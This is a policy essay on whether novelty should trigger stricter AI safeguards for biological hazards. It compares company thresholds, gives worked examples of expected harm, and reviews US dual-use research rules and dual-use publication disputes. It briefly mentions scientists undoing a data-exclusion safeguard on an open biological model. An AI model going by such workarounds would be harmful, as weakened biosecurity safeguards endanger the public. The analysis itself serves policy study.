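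The companies' definitions don't require a new hazard to be worse than a known one. Anthropic sets its upper threshold at harm comparable to COVID-19, and OpenAI describes its Critical level by comparison with agents that US health authorities have listed. If a new agent can count when it is only as bad as an existing one, greater severity can't be the whole reason for treating it more strictly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) avoids this problem by focusing on scale, calling for narrow rules against models that could lead to pathogens capable of causing a "global mass-casualty event", whether or not those pathogens are new.

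Most new biological objects are also harmless, so we should expect one to be harmless if all we know is that it is new. Pannu and colleagues point out that evolution has had time to produce only a tiny fraction of the genetic diversity that is theoretically possible. But nearly all of the remainder would do nothing. Even when researchers used AI to redesign a well-studied bacteriophage, most of the designs failed, and the ones that worked infect bacteria.

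### Defences built for known agents

At its High level, OpenAI expects attacks with known weapons to become more likely and more frequent. At Critical, it worries about a new threat that could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". In the expected-harm formula, High mainly concerns the number of attempts and their chance of success, while Critical mainly concerns the harm when one succeeds.

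*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of AI-designed contagions that "evade detection and resist treatment". Official control lists include only agents that authorities have identified and decided to add.

COVID-19 shows how much preparation can matter. The virus was new to medicine, and more than a million people died before countries began mass vaccination about a year after it appeared. By contrast, doctors can now treat plague with antibiotics, so it would probably kill far fewer people today than it did during the Black Death.

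But a treatment helps only the people who receive it in time. Let H₀ be the number of deaths an agent would cause with no countermeasure, e the share of those deaths that the countermeasure prevents among people who get it, and r the share of people who get it in time. Then:

h = H₀ × (1 − e × r)

Suppose a known agent and a new one would each kill a million people without treatment. A treatment exists only for the known agent, and it prevents 90 per cent of deaths. If everyone gets it in time, the known agent kills 100,000 people and the new one is ten times as bad. If only half the people get it in time, the known agent kills 550,000 and the new one is less than twice as bad. These numbers are invented, but the second situation is easy to imagine in a country with small stocks or poor hospitals.

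Some defences, such as isolation, protective equipment and clean indoor air, don't depend on recognising the agent. They work against many diseases and would reduce deaths from both the known agent and the new one.

Anthropic thinks known weapons are hard to defend against too. In February it gave the difficulty of building robust defences as a reason to prioritise known weapons, then repeated the point for novel ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also says the attacker has the advantage in bioterrorism, without limiting this to new agents. A new hazard is harder to defend against because it has no specific vaccine or treatment, but how much harder depends on how well the defences against the known one would work.

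### Keeping back what nobody has published

The case for restraint depends on timing. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it wants to prevent the risks of new biological capabilities from arriving before the benefits. Pannu and colleagues explain that a mistake would be hard to correct because nobody can recall a model's dangerous output once it is public, and it becomes a blueprint for people, groups and even countries that ignore the rules.

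There is good reason to be cautious about new hazards. Hardly anyone could find out about a hazard that nobody has described, so a model's refusal can prevent almost all of the possible uplift. But refusing can work nearly as well for a known hazard if few people would find and understand the published information without the model.

One developer's restraint also fails if another developer's model gives the same answer. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left some hazardous categories of data out of an openly published biological model. Other scientists undid the precaution within a few weeks.

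Some information about new hazards may already exist in secret. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A model's refusal could still keep everyone else from learning what those states already know.

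Refusing to help with new research could prevent a valuable discovery, which is a greater harm than the delay a researcher usually faces when a model won't repeat a published fact. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only the early research might have struggled to tell whether it would lead to a medicine or a poison.

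### Why new hazards are harder to make

Anthropic considers novel weapons "substantially more difficult" to develop than known ones and says it is much less certain about every aspect of them. A weapon's maker would also be less certain, since they would know that an existing agent can cause disease but would have to find out whether a new one works at all.

Anterola and colleagues show how extra difficulties reduce the chance of success. They divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one, given success at all the earlier stages:

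P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a known hazard requires five stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success is 1 in 32. If a new hazard adds two equally difficult stages, the chance falls to 1 in 128. Multiplying the chances this way can underestimate the true figure, as Anterola and colleagues warn, because some stages have more than one route to success. A team that can try repeatedly also has a better chance than a team with only one attempt.

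The extra difficulty rules out most novices for now. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the fear that bioterrorists will draw on do-it-yourself biology as one of several "myths" about the field. It quotes a 2008 article describing a scenario in which almost anyone of average intelligence could create novel organisms in a garage. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, few novices completed the core laboratory sequence, although the researchers knew it could be done.

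Mowshowitz reports that in August Anthropic roughly estimated the danger from novel weapons. It gave each potential threat actor a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten actors, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches Mowshowitz's overall range.

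If such a weapon did ten times as much damage as COVID-19, the expected damage would be between 0.0005 and 0.2 COVID-sized pandemics per decade. Anthropic also illustrates the stakes with a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19, or about 0.1 per decade. The expected damage from novel weapons could therefore be anywhere from 200 times smaller than in that illustration to twice as large.

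Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons are too low. Anthropic says that secret weapons programmes are probably operating, which is hard to reconcile with its low estimate of the chance of an attempt. He also thinks, based on history, that accidental release is more likely than the company assumes. He asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, which the figures don't show separately.

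Anthropic's overall ratings also leave open which danger is greater. In February the company rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low, but with substantial uncertainty". But its strongest filters targeted known weapons and did not cover every use that might help with a novel one, so the ratings partly compared a danger with strong safeguards to one without them. Webull reports that by August the company rated both risks as low.

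### Comparing the two in numbers

Whether help with a new hazard adds more danger than help with a known one depends on three things:

added expected harm = number of capable actors × change in each one's chance of success × harm if successful

Here a capable actor is a person or team that would try to cause harm and that the model could help. Someone who would try only because the model exists has no chance of success without it. How much the model changes an actor's chance of success also depends on the baseline, which has to be the same on both sides of a comparison.

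Two groups of researchers suggest that AI is most likely to affect the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues call it the term that AI changes most immediately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars involving smaller powers could increase the danger from AI. If such wars spread AI capabilities more widely, it rates an increase in the success rate of catastrophic terrorism "highly likely" (roughly 80 to 90 per cent on the British intelligence scale it uses), but an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 per cent).

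For a worked example with invented numbers, suppose a model could help two groups:

- **Novices with a known hazard.** There are 1,000 of them, the model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and a success kills 10,000 people.
- **Expert teams with a new hazard.** There are 10 of them, the model raises each one's chance by two percentage points, and a success kills a million people.

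The totals are:

1,000 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100,000 expected deaths from the known hazard

10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths from the new hazard

The new hazard adds twice as much expected harm because it is 100 times as deadly in this example. On average, the novices have 10 additional successes in total and the teams have 0.2, so the expected harm would be equal if the new hazard were only 50 times as deadly, killing 500,000 people instead of a million.

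Now suppose the model raises each team's chance by only half a percentage point, and nothing else changes:

10 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths from the new hazard

The known hazard is now twice as bad as the new one, which would have to be 200 times as deadly as the known hazard to be equally bad. A change of one and a half percentage points reversed the ranking, and no existing test could reliably measure a change that small.

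The figures for novices are just as uncertain. The Active Site trial could not show whether models helped with the laboratory work. The number of novices who would try is also open to dispute, and Righetti notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. If 100 novices tried instead of 1,000, the known hazard would add 10,000 expected deaths, and the new one would be worse even if the teams' gain were only half a point.

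The formula also treats ten attacks that kill 10,000 people each as equal to one that kills 100,000. A defender of the novelty line could object that governments would respond after the first of the ten and prevent some of the others. Anthropic makes the related point that rare catastrophes give little warning and few chances to learn. That is a good reason to give extra weight to very large disasters, including those that known agents could cause.

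### Expert teams with a known hazard

The example changes both the hazard and the people, as company thresholds do. To see what novelty adds, we have to compare the same teams working on known and new hazards of equal severity. Suppose the 10 teams could use the model to make a known agent that would also kill a million people. If it raised each team's chance of success by 20 percentage points, because a known agent is easier to make, then:

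10 × 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 expected deaths

That is ten times the original total for the new hazard. With expertise and severity held constant, novelty reduced the added harm because the new weapon was less likely to work.

Anthropic would question the 20-point gain. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI would not help them much. This may explain why its thresholds largely leave out experts working on known hazards. If the gain were only half a percentage point, the total would be 50,000, less than the original 200,000 for the new hazard.

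Mowshowitz mostly rejects the distinction. He accepts that a well-resourced group could probably succeed anyway, but says making the task much easier still matters. His objection seems right for teams that are skilled but not certain to succeed. Even the Soviet facilities with detailed instructions and samples needed the original designers to come and help.

### How much novelty tells us

Novelty is weak evidence of severity, because almost all new biological objects are harmless and some known agents could kill millions. It is stronger evidence when a well-resourced team is building a weapon. Such a team would be unlikely to accept the extra work and uncertainty of a new agent unless it expected an advantage over existing ones, such as greater damage.

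Novelty is better evidence about preparedness. If nobody has seen an agent before, there is unlikely to be a vaccine or treatment designed for it. Knowing that an agent is new is most useful when defences against known agents are effective and easy to get.

Even then, poor preparedness may not make the new hazard the greater danger. In the invented treatment example, having no countermeasure made the new agent about two to ten times as deadly as the known one. In the first comparison between novices and expert teams, the new hazard had to be 50 times as deadly to match the known one. It would therefore have to be at least five times as deadly when both are untreated, and novelty alone is poor evidence that it would be.

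## How life-science research rules define work of concern

Life scientists and governments have argued for more than twenty years about which research needs extra scrutiny, so they have faced a version of the AI companies' problem. The main US definitions since 2004 depend on which organism the research uses, what it is likely to produce, or both, and none makes novelty the deciding test.

### The seven classes in the Fink report

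In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It named seven classes of experiment that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
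- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such experiments before anyone did them, or at least before anyone published them in full, but it did not propose a ban.

Every class describes a result, so repeating somebody else's work on a familiar pathogen could fall into one of them, while discovering a new and harmless soil bacterium would not. The researcher's motive doesn't matter either. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) describes the worry that work meant to improve scientific understanding and public health could also produce results that make biological weapons more effective.

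### Knowledge that others could "directly" misapply

The Fink committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed a definition of "dual use research of concern", which it repeated in NSABB (2008). Research is of concern if, "based on current understanding", people can reasonably expect it to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten, for example, public health, agriculture or the environment.

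The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably. Almost any biological finding could eventually contribute to harm, so without that word the definition would be as open-ended as the mosaic theory. The word can also make a small improvement to a well-known method fit the definition better than a truly new idea, because the improvement might be usable at once while the new idea may need years of development.

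The definition has no exception for knowledge that is already public. However, whether research meets the definition depends on what it would provide, and a project that only confirmed a textbook fact would provide little.

The board also listed seven categories of research that its NSABB communication guidance describes as "warranting assessment". They resemble the Fink report's classes, but the last one covered generating a novel pathogen or toxin as well as bringing back an eradicated or extinct one. When the government wrote its own list five years later, it kept the extinct agents but dropped the word "novel", and the category about creating an agent has since named only agents that used to exist.

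Novelty seems to matter more in the board's advice on publishing. The NSABB draft contains general principles, points to consider when weighing risks and benefits, and suggestions for a communication plan. The board expected scientists to apply these only to research with dual-use potential, not to every abstract, poster, seminar or manuscript. One of the points to consider appears to be whether the paper gives novel information that someone could misuse.

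A paper attracts attention because of what people could do with it, and its novelty then helps determine how to handle it. An editor can withhold only what is not yet public, so the editor needs to know what publication would add. A university deciding whether to approve an experiment has to consider more than novelty, because the experiment could produce a dangerous organism even if another laboratory has already described how.

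### Listed agents and listed outcomes

The U.S. government first made these ideas a condition of its own funding in 2012, after a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The stated purpose of the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) was regular review of research with "certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins". It listed 15 of them and seven experimental outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread.

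Research came under review only if it involved a listed agent and had a listed outcome. Reviewers then decided whether it met a version of the board's definition. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, gives the 2012 wording, which required the possible threat to be "significant". A second policy in 2014 set out what universities and other institutions had to do.

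Novelty could take research out of this policy's scope. A previously unknown pathogen could not be on its list of 15 agents, so a laboratory could study one, or make an unlisted pathogen more transmissible, without triggering a review under the policy. The list included the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, a long-known hazard.

### Enhanced pandemic pathogens

The 2017 framework covered a pathogen if someone had enhanced its ability to spread or cause disease and it was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It had no list of agents, and it excluded pathogens that were circulating in nature or had come from nature, however dangerous.

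The framework is the closest US research policy has come to a novelty line, since it covered pathogens that people had enhanced but not naturally occurring ones. But an enhanced pathogen isn't necessarily new, and the framework applied to using or transferring one as well as creating it. A laboratory that received an enhanced virus from a colleague was therefore covered, even though the virus already existed and both laboratories knew it well.

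There was also a good reason to exclude natural pathogens even if new agents are no worse. A government that declines to fund the creation of an enhanced virus may prevent it from ever existing, but declining to fund research on a virus that is already infecting people only leaves doctors knowing less about it. Other regulations controlled who could hold the most dangerous natural pathogens.

### The 2024 policy and its section on computer models

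The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two approaches and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Category 1 kept the system of agents and outcomes but covered a wider range of agents. Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", for which the government required stricter oversight.

According to a footnote, Category 2 included making a pathogen with pandemic potential from one that had none, as well as enhancing a pathogen that already had it. A developer using OpenAI's definitions might have to decide whether the enhanced pathogen was "known" or "novel". Under the 2024 policy the answer made no difference, because both kinds of pathogen could start a pandemic. As in 2017, the category also included using or transferring such a pathogen.

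The policy did mention novelty in relation to computer models. According to Pannu and colleagues, it recommended oversight of dual-use models that could enable the design of novel biological agents or enhanced pandemic pathogens. But this recommendation was part of voluntary guidance for research outside the policy's scope, and the compulsory requirements relied on outcomes instead.

### What is in force in late 2026

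The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that the term includes a lot of research that isn't high risk.

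The order's definition was meant to separate dangerous research from other research. It covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The University of Maine quotes this opening part of the definition from a notice by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May, the order's definitions superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy, which had been in effect for a day.

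The replacement took more than a year. The White House approved the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions:

1. The research seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one.
2. The research could have "significant negative societal consequences".

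The outcomes are close to those of 2012, but they now apply to any biological agent that can cause harm, whether "naturally occurring, bioengineered, or synthesized". The second condition is therefore the main way to distinguish a pandemic virus from an ordinary laboratory microbe. The consequences can include an information hazard, so the government can count harm from what a project reveals as well as from the organism it makes.

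Research that might meet the definition is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can fund it only after an independent board has reviewed it and advised that it does not meet the definition. The researcher's institution also has to weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent a dangerous result.

The policy replaces its predecessors, but the order's suspension of funding continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The review board was due by 18 October. One passage of the policy gives agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, but another gives them until 16 January 2027. NIH said in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that projects it had identified as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it had its own requirements. Agencies do not appear to have issued the guidance by early December, so the pause probably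 continues.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 | Replaced |
| Executive order of May 2025 | In force, including the suspension of funding |
| Policy of July 2026 | Issued, with agencies still putting it into practice |
| Regulations on who may hold listed dangerous agents and toxins | In force and unchanged by the new policy |
| NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 | A proposal, on which public comment closed in October |

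The policy mainly applies to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal funds for life sciences research must also look for and report dangerous projects funded by others, but the policy doesn't ban privately funded research. According to a footnote, a complete ban would need further legislation.

### Computer design under the new policy

The 2026 policy uses the word "novel" about biological agents once, where it allows purely computational research even if scientists use it "to design novel forms of biological agents". The exception is research that involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent, including one designed on a computer.

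This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's Critical level, where a model's ability to help an expert develop a new threat can be enough to halt work on the model. A biologist with a federal grant may design a new agent on a computer, and the funding ban becomes relevant when the biologist proposes to make the agent.

The government's position has some logic, because a design cannot leak from a laboratory and infect anyone, and most designs would probably fail. But it leaves a gap, because a published design could be useful to someone who doesn't depend on grant funding. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the administration warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 about AI creating "new pathways" for people to make harmful pathogens. For now, the policy responds by having a group of officials monitor how AI and biology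 develop together.

### WHO's broader approach

The World Health Organization's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* (2022) gives governments, funders, universities, publishers and scientists a set of values and practical tools, and leaves each country to adapt them. It isn't binding and has no list of agents and outcomes that triggers review. Its idea of dual-use research of concern is broad and covers work done for a good purpose that someone could easily misapply to cause harm.

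Novelty is not decisive in the WHO framework either. WHO treats laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the wider effects of research as parts of one problem, so a scientist using the framework would consider a new technique and an old pathogen in the same assessment. The drawback is that two careful institutions could reach different decisions about the same project without breaking a rule. The US government needs firmer rules because it has to decide whether to fund the work.

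### Why newness cannot be the trigger

Research is supposed to produce new knowledge. A grant proposal that promised none would normally fail, unless it aimed to check earlier results. If a government required a special review whenever research was likely to produce new knowledge, it would have to review nearly all research.

Novelty would be a poor filter for dangerous research in any field where almost everyone is trying to produce something new. In an invented example, a funder receives 10,000 proposals a year, of which 9,500 aim at a new result and 20 could produce something dangerous. Even if all 20 are among the 9,500, reviewers who screen for novelty can rule out only 5 per cent of the proposals. If 100 proposals could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and all 20 dangerous ones are among them, reviewers who screen for that can rule out 99 per cent.

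The same reasoning applies to new objects, since biologists routinely make bacteria, proteins and cell lines that have never existed before. The 2026 policy does cover mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They would have no precedent, but the policy has no separate category for unprecedented things. It lists them under harm, in a footnote to the outcome of "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent.

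These rules are good evidence against the claim that novelty alone justifies special concern. They are weaker evidence about the claim that repeating known information needs no restriction, because they cover experiments, and the people who wrote them rarely had to consider someone who only repeats a textbook. The closest cases they addressed were reconstructing extinct agents and using existing enhanced pathogens, where they decided that a hazard could need strict control even if it wasn't new. But those rules control physical organisms, which are more dangerous than information about them.

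### What lists miss

A researcher can check a list of agents in a minute, and two people who check it will get the same answer. The United States still uses lists to regulate who may hold the most dangerous agents, and Pannu and colleagues think lists are useful for that purpose.

Pathogen lists have limits as a way to find dangerous research. Pannu and colleagues quote the complaint that they are "both too specific and too ambiguous". Biologists can now often use a part from one organism to give another a new trait, so an organism's name may reveal little about the danger. Lists can also make people complacent about anything missing from them. In a 2006 report on future threats, the National Academies urged policymakers to consider the properties that make an agent dangerous and how new technology could change them.

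Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the latest change in US policy as a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy now covers unlisted agents, but researchers have to predict consequences, which is much harder than checking a list.

### What predictions miss

Scientists complained about the 2026 policy's wording almost immediately. They had already called the 2025 order vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and many thought the new policy had the same problem. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too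 restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins believes the policy was meant to discourage research on infectious disease in general.

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's ASPR calls the policy "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The standard does not seem very clear, because it puts no numbers on the likelihoods it relies on. A project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. One reviewer might set the threshold at a 1 per cent chance and another at 10.

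Small chances also add up. If 1,000 projects each had a 1 in 200 chance of producing a dangerous result, reviewers could reasonably call the danger highly unlikely in every case and approve them all. They should still expect five dangerous results:

1,000 × 1/200 = 5

Too much caution also does harm. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. A scientist who alters a virus to test whether a vaccine would still work may achieve one of the seven outcomes while trying to improve the vaccine. The policy lets reviewers weigh that benefit, but they have to predict it too.

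The U.S. government acknowledged in 2024 that life sciences research "can produce unanticipated results", and wanted people to keep assessing the risks throughout a project. The 2026 policy is stricter. If research turns out to be possibly dangerous gain-of-function work, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

Novelty deserves some weight here. Reviewers have less experience with experiments unlike earlier ones, so their predictions are less reliable and they have more reason to check on the work often. Such an experiment may still be safe. Reviewers might need an extra progress report on an unfamiliar method for studying a harmless plant virus, but they might need to refuse a familiar method for making a human virus more deadly.

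### What carries over to AI models

Pannu and colleagues argue that people who evaluate AI models should use this experience. They mainly recommend testing what a model can do rather than how much it knows about particular pathogens. They match each of the seven outcomes from earlier research policy with abilities that AI might provide. An evaluator would then test, for example, whether a model could help make an agent more transmissible, without first deciding which agents belong on a list.

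The comparison works well at this level because a laboratory and a model can both help produce the same outcome, which is equally harmful whichever one helped. Policymakers have also used the dual-use categories to decide what information scientists should share, which is similar to deciding what a model should tell people.

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to focus on abilities that could lead to pandemics or comparable disasters in animals, plants or the environment. Testing for every accident or crime that involves biology would be impossible, and trying to prevent them all would sacrifice too much useful science. Their reason for concern is the scale of the possible harm, whether a model helps with re-creating old pathogens or with "new biological constructs". They sometimes mention only the new constructs when describing the target, which sounds like a novelty test, but their list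 includes both.

They also warn evaluators against simply copying the laboratory rules, because the old categories could miss things that several AI tools may be able to do together but none could do alone. For example, a chatbot might operate a specialised biological model, which might send designs to an automated laboratory. An evaluator who tested only the chatbot could conclude that it was harmless.

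### Where the comparison with AI fails

A reviewer of laboratory research assesses one project with a stated aim, a named organism and a plan. A model's developer has to assess the model before knowing what anyone will ask it, and so must consider whether any possible use could produce a dangerous outcome, rather than whether one project is likely to. The answer to this broader question will be "yes" much more often. If developers applied the research rule literally and refused to build anything with a non-trivial chance of contributing to harm, they might have to stop building general-purpose models.

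Research rules also depend on a responsible person. The lead scientist has to declare in writing whether the project might be dangerous, name the important staff and report problems. A scientist who lies can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules are designed for scientists who are usually honest, and for dangers that come from accidents or from strangers who misuse the results. With a public model, the person asking may be the attacker, and may have no employer, grant or reputation to lose. A developer could ask users to declare good intentions, but attackers would make the same declaration falsely.

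When an organisation applies to use a version of a model with fewer biology safeguards, the developer can check who its staff are, ask about their work and withdraw access later. This makes life-science policy a better guide to restricted access than to a chatbot that is open to everyone.

Scale makes the difference larger. Imagine that 50 risky research projects take place each year and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an attacker serious help. Now imagine that a model answers 10 million biology questions a year and that each answer has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of doing so:

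50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 cases a year from the projects

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 cases a year from the model

In this invented example, each answer is a thousand times safer than a project, but the model produces 200 times as many cases. The comparison overstates the model's risk because it treats every case as equally serious, and one answer is usually worth much less to an attacker than a finished experiment. Even so, a committee can't take the chance of harm it accepts for one project and apply it to each answer from a model.

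In other respects, a laboratory is more dangerous than a model. It may contain a live pathogen that could infect a worker or escape, and much of research policy exists to prevent such accidents. A model on its own can't cause them, so developers have no reason to copy the extra strictness this risk adds to some laboratory rules unless their model controls laboratory equipment.

The two also differ in how easily someone can correct a mistake. A scientist can stop an experiment when it goes wrong, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights have been published. The developer of such a model has only one chance to predict the consequences, whereas a research institution can reconsider its prediction every year.

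## Publication disputes in the life sciences

Publishing a scientific paper is about as final as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take it back from its readers. Since 2001, scientists, journals and governments have argued in public over several papers about dangerous viruses. Some of the viruses were old, one had disappeared from nature, and others had properties nobody had seen before. If reviewers had treated novelty as decisive, the papers on old viruses should have passed easily and the new results should have been hardest to publish. Journals eventually published all of them, and of the two fiercest arguments, one was about a new result and the other about an old virus.

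### Mousepox, 2001

A team in Australia altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control the mouse population. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people worried that someone might make a similar change to smallpox and defeat the human vaccine.

In *Cutting edge*, Seamark wrote on behalf of the researchers, "We chose total disclosure." They had first consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox authorities, who saw no reason to suppress the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the Australian government did not object either, because the work had not broken the treaty banning biological weapons. But the treaty allows work with a peaceful purpose, so compliance is weak evidence of what a reader could do with the results.

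The government also had a better reason for favouring publication. Lewis and colleagues report that it worried another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. On this view, the surprise was a reason to publish, because other scientists could accidentally create a danger that specialists had not expected.

People disagreed about how surprising the result was. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a different virus. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) called the outcome "not surprising" given what immunologists already knew. In patent law terms, the result was new but perhaps obvious to someone who had read those four papers.

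According to the Federation of American Scientists, CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, stopped giving interviews and later ended the original project before it was complete, even though its worrying result had been published. The result stayed in the literature, but the project never produced the pest control it was meant to lead to.

### Poliovirus in 2002 and horsepox in 2018

In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built poliovirus from scratch. The virus was thoroughly understood, still circulated in several countries, and had an effective vaccine. Some members of the US Congress complained that the journal *Science* had published a blueprint for terrorists. Some biologists objected that the work only confirmed what specialists already expected.

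Both complaints could be partly right. The experiment taught specialists little about polio, but it showed that someone could obtain a virus without having a sample of it. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, the horsepox researchers Noyce and Evans (2018) cite the polio work as evidence that locking up the remaining stocks of a virus no longer keeps it secure.

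A paper by Noyce and Evans, published in January 2018, described the synthesis of horsepox, a virus that scientists had not detected in the wild since the 1980s. Horsepox is not a significant disease in people. Tonix Pharmaceuticals had paid for the work because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. The work raised concern because horsepox is related to smallpox, which survives only in two secure stores. Noyce and Evans accepted that a method for making horsepox could also apply to smallpox.

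Defenders of the paper said that it changed little. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would bring back smallpox, and cited a committee at the publisher, PLOS, which had found no new information that would specifically enable it. Thiel was not a neutral judge, since he had handled the paper as its academic editor, according to Coyne (2018) in *Horsepox*. But DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall*, similarly wrote that "much of this information already exists in the literature". They thought the paper might help only people who were already experienced.

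Among the critics, Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publishing the process lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. KPBS's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) reports the charge that the researchers had in effect revealed the recipe. A later history, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, supports the critics, saying that scientists had considered this kind of synthesis infeasible and that many molecular biologists would be able to follow the published protocol. That is a much larger group than the experienced actors DiEuliis and Gronvall had in mind.

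Showing that a project is feasible can add danger even if every technique behind it is old. Suppose ten skilled teams would each attempt a project only if they thought it had at least an even chance of working. Before anyone has succeeded, they put the chance at one in five, so none of them tries. After a success, they put it at four in five, and all ten try. In this invented example, a one-line announcement would have had the same effect as the full paper. Replying that the methods were already known is therefore reasonable when the objection is to publishing the recipe, but it doesn't address the danger of revealing that the project works.

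The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If that is right, even a small increase in danger would have been hard to justify. After the paper appeared, the US government and companies that make synthetic DNA began considering how to strengthen the screening of orders. This suggests they thought something had changed, though the publicity may have influenced them as much as the science.

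### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

The 1918 flu was among the deadliest known hazards, but by 2005 the virus no longer existed in nature. US government scientists reconstructed it and prepared to publish. The newly formed National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the papers that September and concluded that the scientists should communicate the work openly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) say in *Restricted Science* that the board decided quickly and without much public debate.

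The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* that publishing the virus's genome was extremely foolish because the genome was effectively the design of a weapon, though they did not claim that the virus was new. A virus that has vanished is about as hard for an attacker to obtain as one that nobody has invented, and reconstructing it removes that protection.

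A line between known and new hazards does not account for restoring a lost pathogen. The 1918 influenza virus counts as known because it once existed and historians had described its effects, although for decades nobody could obtain it. A developer who applied this line would put a model that helped restore such a virus on the less dangerous side.

### Bird flu, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

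The US government asked the NSABB to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board could only make recommendations, with no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. In late 2011 it made a recommendation that it later called unprecedented. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions "highlighting the novel outcome" but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

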